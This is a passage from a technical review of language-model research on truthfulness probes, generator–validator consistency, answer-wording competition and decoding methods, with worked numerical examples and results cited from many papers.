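The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts in training, because the researchers removed training questions that overlapped with the test. But it may have learned what right answers in this dataset tend to look like. The correct answer in each training pair was the model's greedy answer, and it had to match the dataset's wording. The incorrect one was sampled at a setting that makes improbable words more common. A probe could do well on such pairs by favouring probable answers, or answers in the dataset's style. Favouring probable answers cannot explain the 9% of questions above, where the right answer was too improbable to appear even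 once, but favouring the dataset's style might explain some of them, since the added answer always had that style.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a task where labels clearly matter. The task was to judge whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. Probes trained on 1,600 labelled requests got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of new requests across four models. The models did substantially worse when they had to classify the requests in words after seeing four examples.

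On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-only classifiers by about 20 to 24 points, so they were not just spotting keywords. However, the labels follow rules that the researchers wrote. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as a request for information even if the user intends to book a room. Such rules are easier to learn from 1,600 examples than from four, so the gap may partly reflect the larger number of labelled examples.

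### Properties that resemble truth

A probe trained on labels can also learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth. Levinstein and Herrmann tested for this by adding "not" to statements. Their probes, trained on other subjects, classified scientific statements with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such statements, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. They then trained new probes, adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53% and 60%.

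Contrast-consistent search did no better in their tests, with an accuracy of 50% to 57%. Its probe had satisfied the formula by learning to detect "not". At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one.

Negation is easy to test for, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. On a list of uncontroversial statements, "true" picks out nearly the same statements as "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers cannot remove this overlap completely, because they can only label statements whose truth they can establish. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, therefore proposes that the beliefs a probe attributes to a model should be logically consistent, or nearly so, as well as accurate.

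Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a person who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are good and all their information comes from the uncle, but he believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, training a probe finds whatever combination of numbers in the hidden states best predicts the labels, and only experiments that change the hidden states can show whether the model uses that combination.

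A probe can also score well just by detecting which questions are hard. Orgad and colleagues fitted probes to the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These probes had no answer to assess, so they could only predict whether the model was likely to get the question right. On trivia, they still reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.85 for probes at the answer itself.

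Being certain is also easy to confuse with being right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict how much probability they would give to the correct option of a multiple-choice question before they answered it. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. But on questions unlike those in the training data, the predictions followed the consistency of the model's answers more closely than their accuracy. The researchers define it as

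consistency = 1 − *H* / log *M*

Here *M* is the number of options and *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for them, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives Sydney 0.97 and Canberra, Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each has a consistency of 0.88, but its probability for the right answer is only 0.01.

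For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). On arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Confidence that tracks consistency is of little use for finding the mistakes a model repeats most, because it is high whenever the model reliably picks the same wrong option.

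In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues similarly found that probes often outperform direct questions because they are better calibrated on uncertain answers. They also found cases in which each method did better on different inputs, and combining the two improved accuracy further. Probes may therefore detect more than uncertainty.

### Why ranking is a stricter test

Gekhman and colleagues reply to this kind of objection by comparing answers to the same question. The question's difficulty and the consistency of the model's replies are the same for every candidate answer, so a rating that tracked only one of these would give every candidate the same score. K would then be 0, because ties count as failures.

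Ranking answers also requires more than recognising errors. A model's hidden states may encode that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without encoding which city is. A probe could then correctly label "Sydney" as wrong but would have no basis for ranking Canberra above Melbourne and Perth.

Training the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly serves the same purpose. If researchers instead label the model's answers to all questions as right or wrong, the right answers come mostly from questions the model can usually answer, and the wrong ones from questions it usually can't. A probe can then succeed by telling the two kinds of question apart.

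Their design handles difficulty and consistency well, but candidates for the same question still differ in wording and in how familiar the names are. It also doesn't address the negation problem, because all the candidates are names rather than denials.

### Does a probe work on other kinds of question?

To test whether hidden states mark correctness in one general way, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. They gave credit for reversed predictions, so an AUROC of 0.3 counted as 0.7. Most scores were above 0.5, but they were rarely better than scores computed from the answers' logits without a probe. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness instead of a universal one.

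Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found even weaker transfer in some cases. They trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models. New probes trained on each of these datasets worked, so the hidden states did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one the original probes had learned. Training on several datasets at once raised the average AUROC on an unseen dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, but it stayed below 0.57 for the three older GPT-2 models.

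Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by removing shortcuts from the training data. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained a probe to detect whether the appended word was appropriate. The two words appear equally often after right answers and equally often after wrong ones, so an answer's length or style alone cannot predict whether the appended word is appropriate.

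The probes were trained only on trivia. On two other sets of questions, they reached AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68, and they beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. On the original trivia, ordinary probes did better for two of the three models. This is consistent with ordinary probes relying partly on quirks of their training set, but the difference may also come partly from the two kinds of probe reading different token positions.

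Some shortcuts remain after the balancing. Suppose short answers are more often right. A non-linear probe, which can respond to combinations of features, could give high scores to short answers followed by "True" and to long answers followed by "False". It would beat guessing without using anything the model had computed about correctness. The best results came from non-linear probes, so those results do not prove that the models, which had only two to three billion parameters, contain a general signal of truth.

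### When do probes beat P(True)?

The advantage of probes over P(True) varies greatly with the questions. Cho and colleagues compared P(True) for Qwen2-7B with a very simple internal rating, which measures whether a hidden state is closer to the average for correct answers or for incorrect ones. On science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 and the internal rating 0.91 to 0.97. On TruthfulQA, the internal rating stayed at 0.93, but P(True) fell to 0.48. Another comparison in the same paper gives P(True) as 0.64 for this model, still far below the probe's 0.94. Their explanation is that the model has learned misconceptions and gives them high probability, so its output probabilities reflect what it has learned rather than whether an answer is correct.

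This seems to conflict with the advantage Gekhman and colleagues found for probes on ordinary facts. The wrong answers may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues took theirs from the datasets, and many of them may be easy to reject. Gekhman and colleagues sampled theirs from the model, and the misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also answers a model is likely to give. P(True) may do as well as probes when the wrong answers are easy to reject, and worse when they are ones the model would give.

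Part of the advantage on TruthfulQA may also come from the labels. The dataset consistently marks popular misconceptions as wrong, so a probe could learn to give lower scores to answers that sound more popular. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler shortcuts. A probe given only an answer's length reached just 0.54, and their own probe still worked on new paraphrases. But neither check would detect a probe that lowers the score of popular beliefs. Such a probe should do badly on ordinary questions, where the popular answer is usually right. The TruthfulQA probe for Mistral-7B averaged 0.39 on those questions, which is worse than guessing.

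## Can a consistent model give a correct answer a low probability?

A low answer probability and a high P(True) can be consistent. When a model is asked to name a noble gas, the probabilities of all its possible replies must add up to 1, so the six naturally occurring noble gases can get at most one-sixth each on average. The validator scores each gas in a separate question, so it can give all six a P(True) close to 1. A model that identifies every noble gas correctly might therefore answer "xenon" only a few percent of the time and still rate it correct whenever asked.

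In practice, models divide probability very unevenly among correct answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of the responses. Maple is also a correct answer, so its low probability is not evidence that a validator would reject it.

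The favourite answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" in general text, yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers to the vegetable prompt. The favourites had an average share of 63%, compared with the 12% they would have had if models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency. Frequency still had some influence, as Parikh found an average rank correlation of 0.30 between a word's frequency and how often models gave it. But adjusting for frequency would leave most of the preference for oak.

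### Competition between wordings

Even when a question has only one right answer, the probability is split among different ways of wording it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes how this can mislead researchers who treat the option with the highest P(a|q) as the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In one example, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves less for the correct option, "Whirlpool bath", and a wrong option may have a higher probability.

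Changing the wording of an option can therefore change the result. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability.

Their remedy is a frequency correction, which subtracts how likely an answer's wording is regardless of whether it is correct:

score = log P(*y*|*x*) − log P(*y*|domain)

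Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and "domain" is a short text that makes answers of the right kind more probable without including the question. For one set of common-sense questions, this text was "? the answer is:". The score, called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of the answer's probability after the question divided by its probability after the domain text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00001 after the domain text, while "Puddle" has 0.006 and 0.0002. "Puddle" is more probable after the question, but "Whirlpool bath" has the higher score because its ratio is 200, compared with 30 for "Puddle".

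A simpler correction would subtract log P(*y*), the answer's log-probability with no text before it. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of P(*y*) varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to predict isolated fragments of documents and many answers are very rare on the web.

With the largest GPT-3 model, the domain correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 10 of 16 test sets, and the length-adjusted probability did so on three. The correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions. The researchers noticed that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which are likely with or without the question. Subtracting that likelihood removes information that helps identify the correct answer.

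To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, the researchers reversed questions about causes and effects. One question asks whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 wrongly gave "it was crowded" the higher probability. It also gave "it was 3:30AM" a log-probability of about −20, compared with −16 for "it was 3 AM", although the two mean nearly the same. In the reversed version, the researchers measured the probability of "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored text is the same for every option, so different wordings cannot compete. GPT-3 gave "the bar closed" a higher probability after "It was 3 AM so", and the log-probability was about −12 whether the time was written as 3 AM or 3:30AM.

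Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason uncorrected probabilities do worse. Their results on the whole set of questions are less clear than the example. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of uncorrected probabilities for four of the eight models, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. The average gain was only 0.7 percentage points. The reversed sentences are sometimes awkward, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

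### When can competition change the answer?

The correction may also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to wording. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, therefore worked out when competition could affect a model's choice at all. Let *y*₁ be the most probable option, *y*₂ the second most probable, and *M* the total probability of all the listed options. The remaining probability, 1 − *M*, belongs to texts that are not on the list. In the worst case, every one of those texts is another wording of *y*₂. Competition cannot have changed the choice if *y*₁ would still win, that is, if

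1 − *M* < P(*y*₁|*x*) − P(*y*₂|*x*)

Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35. Other wordings of "Puddle" can add at most the remaining 0.10, for a total of 0.45, so "Whirlpool bath" would still be ahead.

The earlier invented example about Australia, in which the model sometimes opened with "It's", fails this test. "Sydney" had a probability of 0.32 and "Canberra" 0.30, leaving 0.38 for everything else. Competition could therefore change the choice, and it did, because Canberra had the higher total across all wordings. Competition cannot explain the choice in the real example of the Volvo B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, so "BMW" would have stayed far ahead even if the remaining 0.227 had all gone to other names for Volvo.

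How often the condition holds depends heavily on the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models, including text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. When the prompt contained only the question, the condition held for this model on 0.9% of questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. When the prompt also listed lettered options and asked for a letter, the condition held on 99.9%, which nearly rules out competition as a cause of errors in that format. The 0.9% figure does not show that competition changed the model's choice on the other questions, since much of the remaining probability may belong to irrelevant text.

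Listing the options can raise or lower a model's accuracy. With one worked example in the prompt, lettered options raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 47.5% to 65.3%. For OPT-30B, a model without instruction tuning, they raised the total probability of the options on common-sense questions from 1.6% to 97.3% but lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below guessing. OPT-30B had learned to reply with one of the letters but not to match the letters with the right answers.

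The PMI correction almost always helped when the prompt did not list the options, but it usually hurt the strongest models when the prompt listed them. With lettered options and one worked example, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 52.9%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction introduces a new kind of competition. By Bayes' rule,

P(*y*|*x*) / P(*y*) = P(*x*|*y*) / P(*x*)

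P(*x*) is the same for every option, so the correction ranks answers by P(*x*|*y*), the probability of the question given the answer. "Paris" is the answer to many questions, so the probability is spread across all of them, while an obscure town may fit only a few. The correction can therefore lower the rank of "Paris" even when it is right.

### Trying several wordings of every option

A more direct solution is to give each option several wordings. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, had another model write up to five paraphrases of each option, then scored the option by the highest log-probability among its wordings. Taking the highest tests whether the model knows the answer in any wording, while adding up the probabilities, as Kuhn and colleagues do, measures how likely the model is to express that meaning.

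To separate knowledge from wording, researchers trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. If the tests measured only knowledge, the two sets should have scored about the same. On ARC-Easy, the smaller English model (one billion parameters) scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart. Subtracting log P(*y*) only reduced the gap to 4.4 points. When the models had to write the answers themselves, with worked examples in the prompt, their scores were nearly identical (33.1% and 33.2%).

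The paraphrases worked better than the subtraction. For the models with eight billion parameters, they reduced the difference on MMLU from 3.4 points to 0.4. They also worked within one language. An English model scored 2.3 points higher on ARC-Easy than a model trained on the same text after translation into Spanish and back, and paraphrasing the options reduced that difference to 0.1. Janeiro and colleagues found the same pattern in existing models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

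Rewording can also make questions harder. When the researchers gave only the correct option its best wording, accuracy on ARC questions rose by about 8% to 14%, depending on the model. When they did this only for the wrong options, accuracy fell by about 12% to 13%. Some change in these directions was expected, because choosing the best of several wordings can only help the options that receive it. When every option had paraphrases, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell for both the English and the Spanish models. On ARC-Easy, the English model's accuracy fell because paraphrasing helped the wrong options more than the right ones. Some wrong options had apparently been easy to reject only because of their poor wording.

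### How a consistent generator and validator are related

Some questions, such as "Name a noble gas", have many right answers that are not paraphrases of each other. FLORA, a training method published in 2026, is based on a theorem that covers both paraphrases and distinct answers. The theorem describes an idealized agent that is unsure which answers are valid. Let **v** be a list that marks every possible answer to the question as valid or invalid, and let *p*(**v**) be the probability the agent assigns to this list being correct.

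The validator's probability for an answer *y*, written *p*_V, is the total probability of all the lists that mark *y* as valid. The generator draws a list at random according to these probabilities and then gives one of the answers marked valid. Let π(*y*|**v**) be the probability that it gives *y* after drawing the list **v**. This is 0 if the list marks *y* as invalid, so only the other lists count:

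*p*_G = Σ *p*(**v**) π(*y*|**v**), summed over the lists on which *y* is valid

We can rewrite the sum as *p*_V × *g*, where *g* is the average probability of giving *y* when *y* is valid.

Now suppose somebody asks the agent for a wrong answer. It draws a list in the same way but gives an answer marked invalid. The lists on which *y* is invalid have a total probability of 1 − *p*_V. If *g*′ is the average probability of giving *y* as a wrong answer when it is invalid, then

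*p*_G′ = (1 − *p*_V) × *g*′

Dividing *p*_G by *p*_G′ and rearranging gives the theorem:

*p*_V / (1 − *p*_V) = (*p*_G / *p*_G′) × *r*, where *r* = *g*′ / *g*

The left side is the validator's odds that the answer is valid. The theorem requires *p*_V to be strictly between 0 and 1, and the ratio requires the agent to sometimes give the answer under each instruction.

For example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that xenon is a noble gas. When xenon is valid, the agent names it 5% of the time, because there are other gases to choose from. When xenon is invalid, the agent gives it as a wrong answer 10% of the time. Then:

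- *p*_G = 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045
- *p*_G′ = 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01
- *r* = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2
- odds = (0.045 / 0.01) × 2 = 9

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a probability of 90%. The generator outputs "xenon" only 4.5% of the time, and the validator gives it a 90% probability of being correct, yet the two are perfectly consistent.

A consistent agent's most probable answer can even be one it would reject. Suppose an agent is certain about the six naturally occurring noble gases and gives nitrogen a 30% chance of being one. If it draws a list that includes nitrogen, it always says "nitrogen". Otherwise, it picks one of the six at random. It therefore answers "nitrogen" with probability 0.30 and names each real noble gas with probability of about 0.12. This would be a strange way to answer, since the agent could name a gas it was sure of, but it satisfies the theorem's definition of consistency.

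### Correcting the scores without training

Taking logarithms of the theorem turns it into a correction:

log odds = log *p*_G − log *p*_G′ + log *r*

FLORA estimates *p*_G′ by prompting the model to give a wrong answer and measuring the probability of *y*. A long or unusual answer is improbable whether the model is asked for a right or wrong answer, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect of its wording. Contrastive decoding uses a similar subtraction, but between a strong predictor and a weak one.

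Nobody can compute *r* directly, even for fairly simple questions, so the developers assume that it is close to 1. In the xenon example, this would give odds of 4.5 and a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.9. If *r* is the same for every answer to a question, leaving it out does not change their ranking. The assumption does more harm if *r* varies, for instance because some answers come to mind easily as right answers but rarely as wrong ones.

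The estimate of *p*_G′ also depends on the model using a concept consistently when it gives wrong answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig found adjusted agreement of 0.67 when models judged their own deliberately invalid examples, compared with 0.89 for valid ones.

FLORA's developers tried this correction and a simpler one, which subtracts log P(*y*), on three kinds of task. The first used prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction following. One prompt, for example, requested a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. Some responses met all the requirements and others broke at least one. The second used programming problems from HumanEval, where a correct program had to pass every test. The third asked for members of ten categories, such as furniture. The developers used Gemma-4-31B for programming and Gemma-2-9B for the other two tasks.

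They measured the generator's AUROC separately for each prompt and averaged the results. They also measured the correlation between the generator's and validator's scores. Both measures are multiplied by 100 here:

| Task | Measure | Uncorrected | Minus log P(*y*) | Minus log *p*_G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (IFEval) | AUROC | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
| | Correlation | 16.3 | 44.0 | 25.3 |
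| Programming (HumanEval) | AUROC | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |
| | Correlation | 34.1 | 22.4 | 38.5 |
| Category membership | AUROC | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| | Correlation | 31.5 | 50.0 | 48.0 |

On IFEval, the uncorrected score separated correct from incorrect responses only a little better than guessing, but subtracting log P(*y*) made it quite good at this. Because the model had not changed, a good part of the apparent gap on this task came from comparing the validator with an unsuitable score.

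On HumanEval, subtracting log P(*y*) made the generator's score better at identifying correct programs but lowered its correlation with the validator from 34.1 to 22.4. The AUROC gains on this task may be larger than they would be for ordinary programs, because the developers had put the variable names of the correct programs in capital letters to make those programs less likely, and the corrections are designed to fix this kind of problem.

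None of the corrected correlations exceeds 50, so much of the disagreement remains. Some of it may be real inconsistency, and some may come from differences in *r* between answers or from poor estimates of the subtracted quantities.

### Training the generator to follow the validator

FLORA trains the generator so that its corrected scores rank two responses to the same prompt in the same order as the validator does. One version corrects the scores by subtracting log P(*y*), and the other by subtracting log *p*_G′. The researchers compared FLORA with other methods, including RankAlign, using the correction that had worked best on each task before training.

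On IFEval, the first version raised Gemma-2-9B's AUROC by 6.9 points and its correlation by 27.3. The second version lowered AUROC by 17.4 points, perhaps partly because training used one correction and the test used the other. On HumanEval, the second version raised Gemma-4-31B's AUROC from 72.9 to 94.2 and its correlation from 22.4 to 76.3. The correction had lowered that starting correlation from 34.1, but the increase would still be large if measured from 34.1.

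Other methods sometimes did about as well as FLORA or better. On category membership, RankAlign and FLORA performed about equally well. For Qwen3.5-9B on HumanEval, ordinary fine-tuning reached an AUROC of 94.1, compared with 88.9 for the better version of FLORA.

To isolate the effect of the correction, the developers repeated the training without it but still used it in the test. Without the correction in training, AUROC was 6.6 points lower on IFEval, 6.3 on HumanEval and 1.6 on category membership. Most of the 21-point gain on HumanEval therefore came from other parts of the training.

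Training could also have produced agreement by making the validator worse, but on HumanEval, Gemma's accuracy as a validator rose from 71.4% to 88.3% with the second version. On category membership, its validator accuracy fell slightly, from 87.1% to about 85% with either version.

All of these tests rank responses that the researchers collected in advance, many written by other models. They do not show that FLORA improves the answers a model gives under greedy decoding, because AUROC, like K, can rise while the model's top answer stays the same.

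## How much of the gap comes from the way text is decoded?

Decoding is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. If the probabilities favour the right answer but decoding misses it, the generator gives a wrong answer that the validator may well reject. A better procedure would then close the gap without changing the model.

*Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of translation systems, distinguishes search errors from model errors. A search error occurs when decoding fails to find the mode, the answer with the highest probability. A model error, which better search can't fix, occurs when the model gives a worse answer a higher probability than a better one.

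Suppose a user asks in which city colonists threw tea into the harbour in 1773, and the model gives "New" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Boston" 0.4. After "New", the next token is "York" with probability 0.5, "Haven" with 0.3 and "London" with 0.2. Greedy decoding picks "New" and then "York", which has a total probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The most probable answer is "Boston", at 0.40, and it is also correct, so the mistake is a search error.

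Now suppose the user asks which city is home to Yale University, and the model has the same probabilities. The right answer, New Haven, has a probability of only 0.18. A perfect search would still return the wrong answer, "Boston", because the model gives it the highest probability.

An answer with a probability above one half must be the mode, since all the other answers together have less than one half. In two earlier examples, "Sydney" had a probability of 0.61 and "BMW" had 0.761, so both were model errors that no search could have corrected.

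### Common ways of decoding

Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step instead of one. With a beam of two, it keeps both "New" and "Boston" in the tea example. After the next step, "Boston" (0.40) is ahead of "New York" (0.30), so beam search finds the mode. A wider beam misses the mode less often but can still miss it.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so it returns "Boston" 40% of the time. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how random the draw is. The program divides every logit by *T* before applying softmax, which has the same effect as raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to add up to 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and as *T* approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

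Lowering the temperature can therefore make sampling less likely to produce the model's most probable answer. At *T* = 0.5, the probability of "New" rises from 0.6 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. "Boston" falls from 0.40 to 0.31, while "New York" rises from 0.30 to 0.46.

Self-consistency samples several responses, usually with some reasoning in each, and returns the most common final answer. This is a way to find the answer with the highest total probability, whatever the wording. In the earlier example where the model sometimes opened with "It's", greedy decoding gave Melbourne and the mode was Sydney, but a vote over many samples would probably have given Canberra.

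Voting fails if the model usually makes the same mistake. On trivia questions where Mistral-7B mostly repeated one wrong answer, Orgad and colleagues found that voting got none right, choosing a sample at random got 20% right, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score got 27% right. But on questions the model mostly answered correctly, voting got 100% right and choosing by probe score got 91%.

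### What exact search found in translation

For years, researchers could only estimate how many search errors translation systems made, because finding the most probable translation seemed impossible. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used the fact that every added token lowers a translation's probability to narrow the search. They dropped a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the most probable complete translation found so far.

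They applied it to a system that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one, and higher is better:

| Decoding | Search errors (%) | Empty translations (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0.0 | 51.8 | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and beam search produced good translations largely because they failed to find the most probable one.

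For nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty. This is partly because a long sentence has many acceptable translations, and the probability is divided among them, while there is only one empty translation.

Constraining the length of its translations did not make exact search much more useful. On about half of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne used it to find the most probable translation that was as long as beam search's. These translations had a BLEU score of 37.0, the same as those from beam search.

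The most probable output of a general language model can also be empty. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) found this for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Yoshida and colleagues also show that a model could match its training data perfectly and still have a bad mode. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally common good translations, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of 10 equally common bad ones instead. Each bad translation has a probability of ε/10 and each good one (1 − ε)/20, so the mode is bad only if ε is above one third. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible good abstracts. If it also had 10 bad ones, the mode would be bad whenever ε was above about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. With ε just above that threshold, anyone sampling from the model would almost never see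 a bad abstract.

Short factual questions have far fewer good answers, so they should suffer less from this problem. Consistent with this, most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable output was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer.

### The mode can be a rare answer

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the most probable translation is a poor summary of what a translation model has learned. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. When the samples for a sentence included an empty translation, it appeared 1.2 times on average. When the models translated between English and Nepali or Sinhala on unfamiliar kinds of text, the samples included beam search's translation for less than 9% of sentences.

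They recommend choosing the sample that is most similar, on average, to the others. This method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, picks the candidate *h* with the highest value of

(1/*S*) Σ *u*(*y*ₛ, *h*)

Here *y*₁ to *y*_S are the samples and *u* measures how similar two texts are. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles none of the other samples. If *u* is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the ideal version of the rule returns the mode. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this fact to argue that maximizing probability is the wrong goal, because it treats a nearly right answer as no better than a completely wrong one. If *u* is 1 when two responses reach the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes the majority vote of self-consistency.

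On METEOR, another measure of translation quality, this method with 30 samples scored 26.0 against beam search's 24.3 on unfamiliar text in the Nepali and Sinhala pairs. It did worse than beam search between English and German, scoring 34.4 against 37.1.

### Are more probable answers more often right?

Translation results may not carry over to questions with one right answer. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with up to about eight billion parameters. The benchmarks were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (science), MMLU (exam questions), MedQA (medicine), HumanEval (programming) and IFEval (following instructions).

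Four of the methods adjust the choice of each token:

- low-temperature sampling;
- top-*k* sampling, which considers only the *k* most probable tokens;
- top-*p* sampling, which considers the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds *p*;
- ε-sampling, which ignores tokens below a fixed probability.

Two other methods, beam search and best-of-*N*, are meant to find the mode, which is the single most probable response. Best-of-*N* samples *N* responses and keeps the most probable. The last two methods are versions of power sampling, which favours responses with a high overall probability.

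Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship between probability and correctness in four ways:

| What they compared | Were more probable responses more often correct? |
|---|---|
| Answers to different questions | Usually, and most clearly on MATH500 |
| Settings of one decoding method | No consistent pattern |
| Different decoding methods | No consistent pattern |
| Responses to the same question | Not on average, except on MATH500 |

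For the comparison between questions, responses were sorted by log-probability into ten equal groups, and each group's average log-probability was compared with its accuracy. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, the correlation was almost perfect. Grouping makes correlations look stronger than they are for individual responses, but the direction was usually the same without it. The main exception was IFEval, where more probable responses from models without instruction tuning were less often correct.

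Differences in difficulty could produce most of this pattern, since a model's answers to easy questions tend to be both probable and right.

For each question, the researchers took 32 responses sampled at a temperature of 0.25 and correlated their log-probabilities with their correctness. On five benchmarks, the correlations were spread evenly around zero. The average was positive only on MATH500. The correlation tended to be higher on questions where more of the 32 responses were right.

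This is evidence against the idea that better search would close the gap. Searching for more probable answers improves accuracy only if a question's more probable answers are more often right. In these tests, changing a method's settings almost always raised the probability of its responses, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even with the best setting for each. For self-consistency, weighting the votes by probability mostly did worse than counting them equally.

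The evidence is weaker for short answers. Most responses here included reasoning and could be up to 3,072 tokens long, so their probability depended on the wording and length of the reasoning as well as the final answer. Sampling at a low temperature also leaves out improbable responses, which may hide a correlation. But on Gekhman and colleagues' short factual questions, choosing the most probable of 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.3%, so search errors seem to explain little of the gap there too.

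### The case for power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, present the best evidence that a model's probabilities contain better answers than ordinary decoding finds. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and samples in proportion to the results. Low-temperature sampling does something similar to each token separately. In the tea example, with α = 2 and the matching temperature of 0.5, the two methods favour different answers:

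| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| New York | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| New Haven | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| New London | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Low temperature favours "New" because it is the more probable first token, even though its probability is then split among three cities. Power sampling accounts for the split. The same problem can arise in reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model starts by guessing with probability 0.6 and by planning with probability 0.4. Planning leads to the right answer much more often, but a low temperature makes the model guess even more often.

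Because nobody can list every possible response, Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program picks a random position in a response, regenerates everything after it, and replaces the old response *x* with the new one *x*′ with probability

min{1, [*p*(*x*′)^α *q*(*x*|*x*′)] / [*p*(*x*)^α *q*(*x*′|*x*)]}

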